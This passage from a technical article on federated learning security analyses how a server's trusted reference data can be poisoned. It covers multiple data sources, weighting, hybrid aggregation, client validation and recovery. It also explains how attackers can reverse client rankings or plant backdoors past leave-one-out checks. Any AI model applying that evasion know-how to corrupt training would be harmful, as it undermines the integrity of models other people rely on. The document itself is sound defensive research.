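Separate sources protect the server from an attacker who can reach only one of them, but not from one who can reach them all. They can even slightly reduce the number of examples the second attacker has to plant. In this model, reversing the ranking takes three planted examples if the server ranks by the pooled dataset, but only two, one in each of two sources, if it keeps the sources separate.

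The median also leaves a corrupted source some influence. If two clean sources give an honest client scores of 0.30 and 0.50, a corrupted third source can move the median anywhere between those values, but not outside them. That may still be enough to reverse a close ranking. If the clean sources give a malicious client 0.15 and 0.35, the third source can set the honest client's median to 0.30 and the malicious client's to 0.35.

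A server could instead combine the reference updates first, by taking the median of each parameter, and then calculate one score per client. This is less safe because the corrupted source could shift the median of every parameter towards whichever of the two clean values better suits the attacker, and small shifts in millions of parameters can add up to a large change of direction.

### How often most sources are bad

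Call a source bad if it contains enough poison to reverse its own ranking of clients. If each of three sources is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are bad is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. With five sources, the chance that at least three are bad is 0.86%.

These figures assume that the sources are independent, which is hard to achieve. Two labeling companies may hire the same subcontractor. Two lists of web images may include the same lapsed domains, and one administrator may have write access to every source. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that such a shared cause makes all the sources bad at once.

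| Number of sources | Independent sources only | With a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |

The risk never falls below 2%, however many sources the provider adds. Going from five sources to nine reduces it by only 0.7 percentage points, while removing the shared cause from five sources reduces it by nearly 2 points. A provider with three or more sources should therefore look for the people, companies, web hosts and software that its sources share before paying for another source.

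More sources also make it more likely that at least one is poisoned. If each source has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 27% with three sources and 41% with five. A server that rejected any client that failed the check against a single source would therefore become easier to attack with each source added.

### Giving some sources more weight

Cao and colleagues suggest a "hierarchical root of trust", in which the root dataset contains subsets with different levels of trust and the more trusted subsets have a larger effect. They leave the idea to future work and do not say how to set the levels or combine the subsets.

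With three sources, the choice of weights has a limited effect on a weighted vote. If employees' data has a weight of 0.4 and the other two sources have 0.3 each, any two sources can outvote the third, as they could with equal weights. If employees' data has a weight of 0.6, it decides every vote alone. Giving one source more influence than the others without letting it decide alone requires more than three sources.

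Relying on the best source alone can be the right choice. Suppose employees' data is bad with probability 1% and each of two public datasets with probability 10%. An equal vote among the three then fails about 1.2% of the time, compared with 1% for the employees' data alone. The public datasets are still useful for comparison, because a disagreement may be the first sign of a problem with the employees' data.

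### Weighting sources by their distance from reference data

The weights can also come from the data. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, train a model on data from many sources of unknown quality and give less weight to sources that differ from a small reference dataset. They measure the difference by what they call the discrepancy:

dᵢ = max over h of | Lᵢ(h) − L_T(h) |

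Here h is any model of the type they are training, Lᵢ(h) is its average loss on source i, and L_T(h) is its average loss on the reference dataset. The discrepancy is large if some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other. For two-class tasks, they estimate it by flipping the labels of one dataset and training a classifier on both together. A classifier that fits the combined data closely does well on one original dataset and badly on the other.

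The weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Konstantinov and Lampert choose them to minimize

Σ αᵢ dᵢ + λ √( Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ )

where mᵢ is the number of examples in source i. The left-hand term favors sources that resemble the reference data. The right-hand term favors spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces sampling noise. Both terms come from an upper bound that they prove on the trained model's expected loss. The setting λ controls the balance, and they choose it by cross-validation on the reference data, which means repeatedly training with part of that data held back for testing.

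For example, three sources might have 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. At λ = 1, the two sources with the lower discrepancy get half the weight each and the third gets none. At λ = 10, the weights are about 40%, 40% and 19%.

Unlike a vote, this method doesn't need most sources to be good. Konstantinov and Lampert tested it on photographs of animals, with 59 sources of 500 images and a clean reference dataset of the same size. They compared methods on 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals, each with six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels and blurred images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, their method did significantly better than a median of the sources' predictions in 504 of the 510 comparisons, and significantly better than training on the reference dataset alone in 442 of them. When every source was corrupted, it did about as well as training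 on the reference dataset alone.

A provider could adapt the method by using a small, closely supervised dataset as the reference and weighting its larger sources by their distance from it. But the reference dataset would still have to be clean. If an attacker poisoned it, sources with the same poison would look more trustworthy, and the provider would also be using poisoned data to choose λ.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting small amounts of poison. Replacing 1% of a source's examples can change any model's error rate on that source by at most one percentage point, so it can raise the discrepancy by at most 0.01. With 100 reference examples, sampling noise alone moves a 10% error rate by about three points either way. The method can therefore identify a source that is mostly wrong, but it would probably miss one with 1% poison. In the earlier calculations, that amount was enough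 to reverse the ranking late in training.

### What splitting a small dataset costs

Splitting 300 examples into three sources of 100 makes each reference update about 1.7 times as noisy as one computed from all 300, because the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

Suppose that with 300 examples, the noise in the reference update has the same length as its useful part and is at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the reference and the true direction is then 0.71. With 100 examples it falls to 0.50, and with 60 to 0.41. Taking the median over sources recovers some of this loss. But noisier references also make the scores of honest and malicious clients more likely to overlap, and this overlap lets a corrupted source reverse a ranking.

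Validation tests can lose fairly little accuracy when the server keeps its sources separate instead of pooling them. In the earlier comparison of a 90% accurate honest model with an 89% accurate backdoored one, a test on 100 clean examples ranked the backdoored model higher about a third of the time, if a coin toss decides ties. A majority vote of three such tests, each on a separate dataset, would make that mistake about 25% of the time, and a single test on a pooled dataset of 300 examples about 22%.

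Very small sources have a more serious problem. If a provider splits 100 examples of ten classes into five sources, each source has two examples per class, and one wrong label corrupts half a class. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, 100 root examples were enough, so a provider that wants three sources should collect about 100 for each. The extra sources add little computation, because the server trains on only a few hundred examples per round.

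### Signs to watch during training

Without seeing any client's data, the server can check each round for several signs that its trusted data is corrupted. None of these signs is proof, as the last column shows.

| Sign | What corrupted trusted data can do | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clients scoring zero | Increase it, if honest clients lose their scores | Many malicious clients, or honest clients with unusual data |
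| Angle between the reference update and the median client update | Widen it | A malicious majority, or a model that has nearly finished learning |
| Agreement between sources | Reduce it, if the attacker reached only some sources | Sources that cover different populations, or small samples |
| Effect of leaving out one example or source | Make one example or source turn the reference sharply | A rare but correct example |

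The share of zero scores can stay the same during an attack, because a backdoor at right angles to honest updates doesn't reduce any honest client's score to zero. The angle to the median client update would show this kind of attack more clearly. In the worked example with 5% poison, that angle grows from about 3 degrees early in training to 46 degrees at a = 0.05 and 79 degrees at a = 0.01.

Real systems start from a much wider angle. In the sketch experiment, the average honest score was about 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 66 degrees for a typical client. An alarm set at a fixed angle would probably go off too often or not at all, so a provider needs to record what is normal for its own system at each stage of training, preferably in a trial run with clients it controls.

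The server measures the effect of one root example by calculating the example's gradient and subtracting its share from the average. Suppose one of 100 root examples is bad, with a = 0.01 and b = 1, so that the reference update is about 45 degrees away from the honest direction. The bad example is easy to find because leaving it out removes the whole deviation, while leaving out any other changes almost nothing.

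An attacker can defeat this test by planting several similar examples. If five of 100 examples are planted, the reference is 79 degrees away from the honest direction, and leaving out one of the five reduces this only to 77 degrees. The server should therefore also use the source record to leave out whole groups, such as everything from one contributor, one day's uploads or one web host. If all five planted examples came from the same account, leaving out that account's examples removes the deviation.

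A check with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round will raise about ten false alarms in a run of 1,000 rounds. If the provider acts only after three alarms in a row, and the rounds are independent, it will act on false alarms in only about one run in 1,000. Neighboring rounds resemble each other, so the actual rate of such mistakes would be higher. Waiting for three alarms also gives an attack more time to work.

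### When the server and the clients disagree

If the reference update points in one direction and seven of ten client updates point in another, the trusted data may be poisoned or the seven clients may be malicious. The server receives the same vectors in both cases. The updates may also disagree because the trusted data and the clients' data come from different populations.

When most clients disagree with the reference, the provider can't tell which is wrong by counting clients. FLTrust is meant to work even when most clients are malicious, and a provider gives up that protection if it sides with the majority whenever the two disagree. But if it always sides with the reference, it has no protection against poisoned root data.

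When the root data and the clients disagree, a third source can sometimes show which is wrong. Suppose a photo app company uses its employees' pictures as root data, and seven of its ten clients suddenly score zero. The company buys 100 new pictures from a labeling firm with no connection to its employees or users. Against the new pictures, the seven clients score about 0.4 and the other three score close to zero.

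Suppose that, before the disagreement, three problems each had a 5% chance of being present: bad pictures from the employees, a malicious majority of clients, and bad pictures from the labeling firm. The first disagreement makes the first two equally likely. The new result leaves two possibilities: either only the employees' pictures are bad, or the clients and the labeling firm are both bad and happen to agree. If the three problems are independent, the odds are 19 to 1 that the employees' pictures are the problem. The company can then leave out groups of those pictures to find the ones that change the reference's direction, and have someone inspect them.

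The same test fails if the company asks its users for the new pictures. One attacker may run most of the accounts and supply both the client updates and the pictures. The new pictures would then agree with the seven clients whether those clients were honest or malicious, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1. A public dataset used as a third source could disagree with both sides because it covers a different population.

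While a disagreement between sources is unresolved, the provider can pause training and keep the last model it has reason to trust. This delays training, and an attacker could cause disagreements on purpose to delay it further. Pausing is still safer than automatically choosing which source to trust, as several defenses do.

### Adding a score based on other clients

A server can reduce its dependence on root data by giving each client a confidence score as well as a trust score. To compute the confidence score, it groups similar client updates into clusters, assumes the largest cluster is honest, and measures how closely each update matches that cluster's average. The final score is a weighted mixture of the two. If most clients have low trust scores, the server treats the root data as unrepresentative and gives more weight to the confidence scores.

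The confidence scores can protect honest clients from some poisoned root data. If two of ten clients are malicious and the poison gives the eight honest clients a trust score of zero, the confidence scores can keep those eight in the average. The length of the reference update would still set the size of each step, so poison could slow or speed up training.

This rule adds the assumption that honest clients form the largest cluster. If seven of ten clients are malicious and the root data is clean, the low trust scores are correct, but the rule treats them as a sign of bad root data and shifts weight to the malicious cluster. The shift may also come too late if malicious clients score above honest ones but honest clients keep moderate trust scores.

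### Hybrid defenses

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, apply several aggregation rules to the same client updates in every round. They argue that each existing rule fails against some attack, so a server should not rely on one rule when the attack can't be predicted.

In the Hybrid-R version, the server computes the model that each rule would produce and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its own dataset, which had 100 examples in the tests. The choice still depends entirely on the server's data, so poisoned validation data could make the server choose the rule that admits the most malicious influence. The damage is limited, though, because the server can only choose among the models that the rules produce. If every rule in the set handles the attack well, even a bad choice does little harm.

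Hybrid-NR uses no server data. It passes the results of several rules to a final rule, which groups similar results and averages the largest group. It therefore depends on most rules giving good results and on the final rule separating those from bad ones. In the tests, the final rule was FreqFed, which compares the low-frequency parts of updates. Hybrid-NR withstood a combination of two attacks, with half of the malicious clients using each. FreqFed alone failed against this combination, although it withstood each attack separately.

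The tests had 30 clients and 100 rounds. With 30% to 50% of clients malicious, both versions lost well under 10 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the attacks, on clothing images and small color photographs. Under one attack on the photographs, Hybrid-R, which uses server data, did worse than Hybrid-NR, which does not. Yue and colleagues suggest this may be because the server overfits to a small dataset when it uses that data in every round. On the photographs, a hybrid defense took about three to six times as long to run as a single rule.

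### Letting clients do the validation

FLShield, from Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, replaces the server's validation data with data that clients already hold. Sending one client's update to another could expose private data, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from an update. The server therefore sends out mixtures. A round works as follows:

1. The server builds a test model for each client update. It mixes the update with others that point in a similar direction, at a ratio of 25% to 75%. A version for large systems groups the updates into clusters and averages each cluster instead.
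2. Randomly chosen clients, called validators, measure how much each test model changes the loss on every class, compared with the current model.
3. The server discards reports that look like outliers and averages the rest.
4. It ranks the test models by their worst class and accepts the top half.
5. It limits the length of the accepted client updates and averages the original updates, not the mixtures.

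Reporting each class separately helps when clients hold different data. A validator with many pictures of cats and few of dogs can still give a comparable figure for both.

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield with 40% malicious clients. In one attack on small color photographs, malicious clients relabeled pictures of one class as another. The final model recognized 51% of the pictures in that class under plain averaging and 57% under FLTrust. With FLShield it recognized 81% or 84%, depending on the version, compared with 84% when the server removed every malicious update.

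A malicious client can also become a validator and send false reports, so the outlier filter is essential. When malicious validators did this and the server didn't filter the reports, the model recognized only 16% of the attacked class, far less than under plain averaging.

FLShield assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but a small panel of validators can still have a malicious majority. If 40% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten validators at random, at least six will be malicious in about one round in six. If 20% of clients are malicious, this happens in fewer than one round in 100.

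Honest validators' data contains no triggers, so they can notice a backdoored update only if it damages ordinary performance, which it usually did in the tests. When malicious clients used very few triggered pictures, their test models reached the top half, but Kabir and colleagues found that such a weak backdoor barely worked even under plain averaging. An attacker who could teach the model the trigger without damaging ordinary performance would be harder to stop.

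The next table sets out what each design depends on.

| Design | Does it still need clean server data? | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source per reference, with a vote | Yes, in most sources | Few shared causes | One attacker reaches most sources |
| Added confidence scores | Partly | Honest clients form the largest cluster | A malicious majority |
| Hybrid-R | Yes | At least one rule works and the data selects it | Poisoned data selects a weak rule |
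| Hybrid-NR | No | Most rules give good results | An attack defeats several rules at once |
| FLShield | No | An honest majority of clients and validators | A malicious majority, or undetected false reports |

The choice between client validation and server-held datasets depends on which the attacker can corrupt more easily. In a consortium of ten known hospitals, it is reasonable to assume that most clients are honest, so client validation may be safer than a dataset that one administrator can edit. In an app where anyone can open accounts, an attacker may find it easier to control most of the clients than to corrupt several separately managed datasets.

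### Recovering from a corrupted trusted dataset

Removing the bad examples protects later rounds but does not repair the model. The provider should first stop training and keep a copy of the corrupted dataset, the logs and all saved models. It should then replace the data, preferably from a different source. If a disloyal employee planted the examples, new data from the same team could also be poisoned.

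Next, the provider returns to an earlier model. The safe choice is the last one saved before the bad examples entered the dataset, and the source record should show when that happened. Relying on the date of the first alarm is unsafe because a backdoor can develop many rounds before anyone notices. If the dataset was already bad when training began, the provider has to go back to the starting model. A later model may be usable if the poison had little effect in early rounds, but the provider would need clean data and good tests to show that.

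If the server stored each round's client updates and model, it can rescore past rounds. It uses the replacement data to compute a new reference update at each saved model, then compares the new trust scores with the old ones. Clients whose scores fall sharply may have been working with whoever planted the poisoned examples. Honest clients that scored zero because of the poison will score higher.

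The server can correct the first affected round exactly by averaging the stored updates with the new scores. It can't do the same for later rounds, because clients computed those updates from the poisoned model. Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is 10, and an honest client always moves it halfway there. A poisoned round took the parameter from 0 to −10, so the client's next update was +10. If the corrected round takes the parameter to 5 instead, the right update is +2.5. Adding the stored +10 would overshoot to 15.

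FedRecover saves clients much of the work of retraining a model after malicious clients are removed. The server uses stored models and updates to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent from the corrected model, and asks them for real updates only in some rounds. But FedRecover needs a separate detection method to supply the list of malicious clients, and it was not built to repair a corrupted trusted dataset. If the server used that dataset to draw up the list, it might remove honest clients and keep malicious ones.

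FLForensics traces malicious clients after a poisoned model is in use. It takes an input that the model got wrong because of the attack and uses stored training information to estimate how much each client contributed to the error. It does not trace the error to examples in the server's dataset. A provider that looked only at clients could therefore remove the malicious ones but keep the poisoned dataset, which could let in the next group of malicious clients.

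Storing every update from 100 clients over 1,000 rounds takes 400 gigabytes for a model of one million parameters at four bytes each. Stored updates also put clients' privacy at risk, and the server can't store them in systems that use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. The server can save space by keeping only the saved models, all scores and the reference update from each source. For three sources, the reference updates take 12 gigabytes. These records can show when the sources began to disagree, but the server can't use them to score the clients again.

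The provider should test the recovered model before using it, and should check more than its accuracy on ordinary data. If the bad examples carried a trigger, the provider can add that trigger to clean test pictures and check whether the model still gives the attacker's label.
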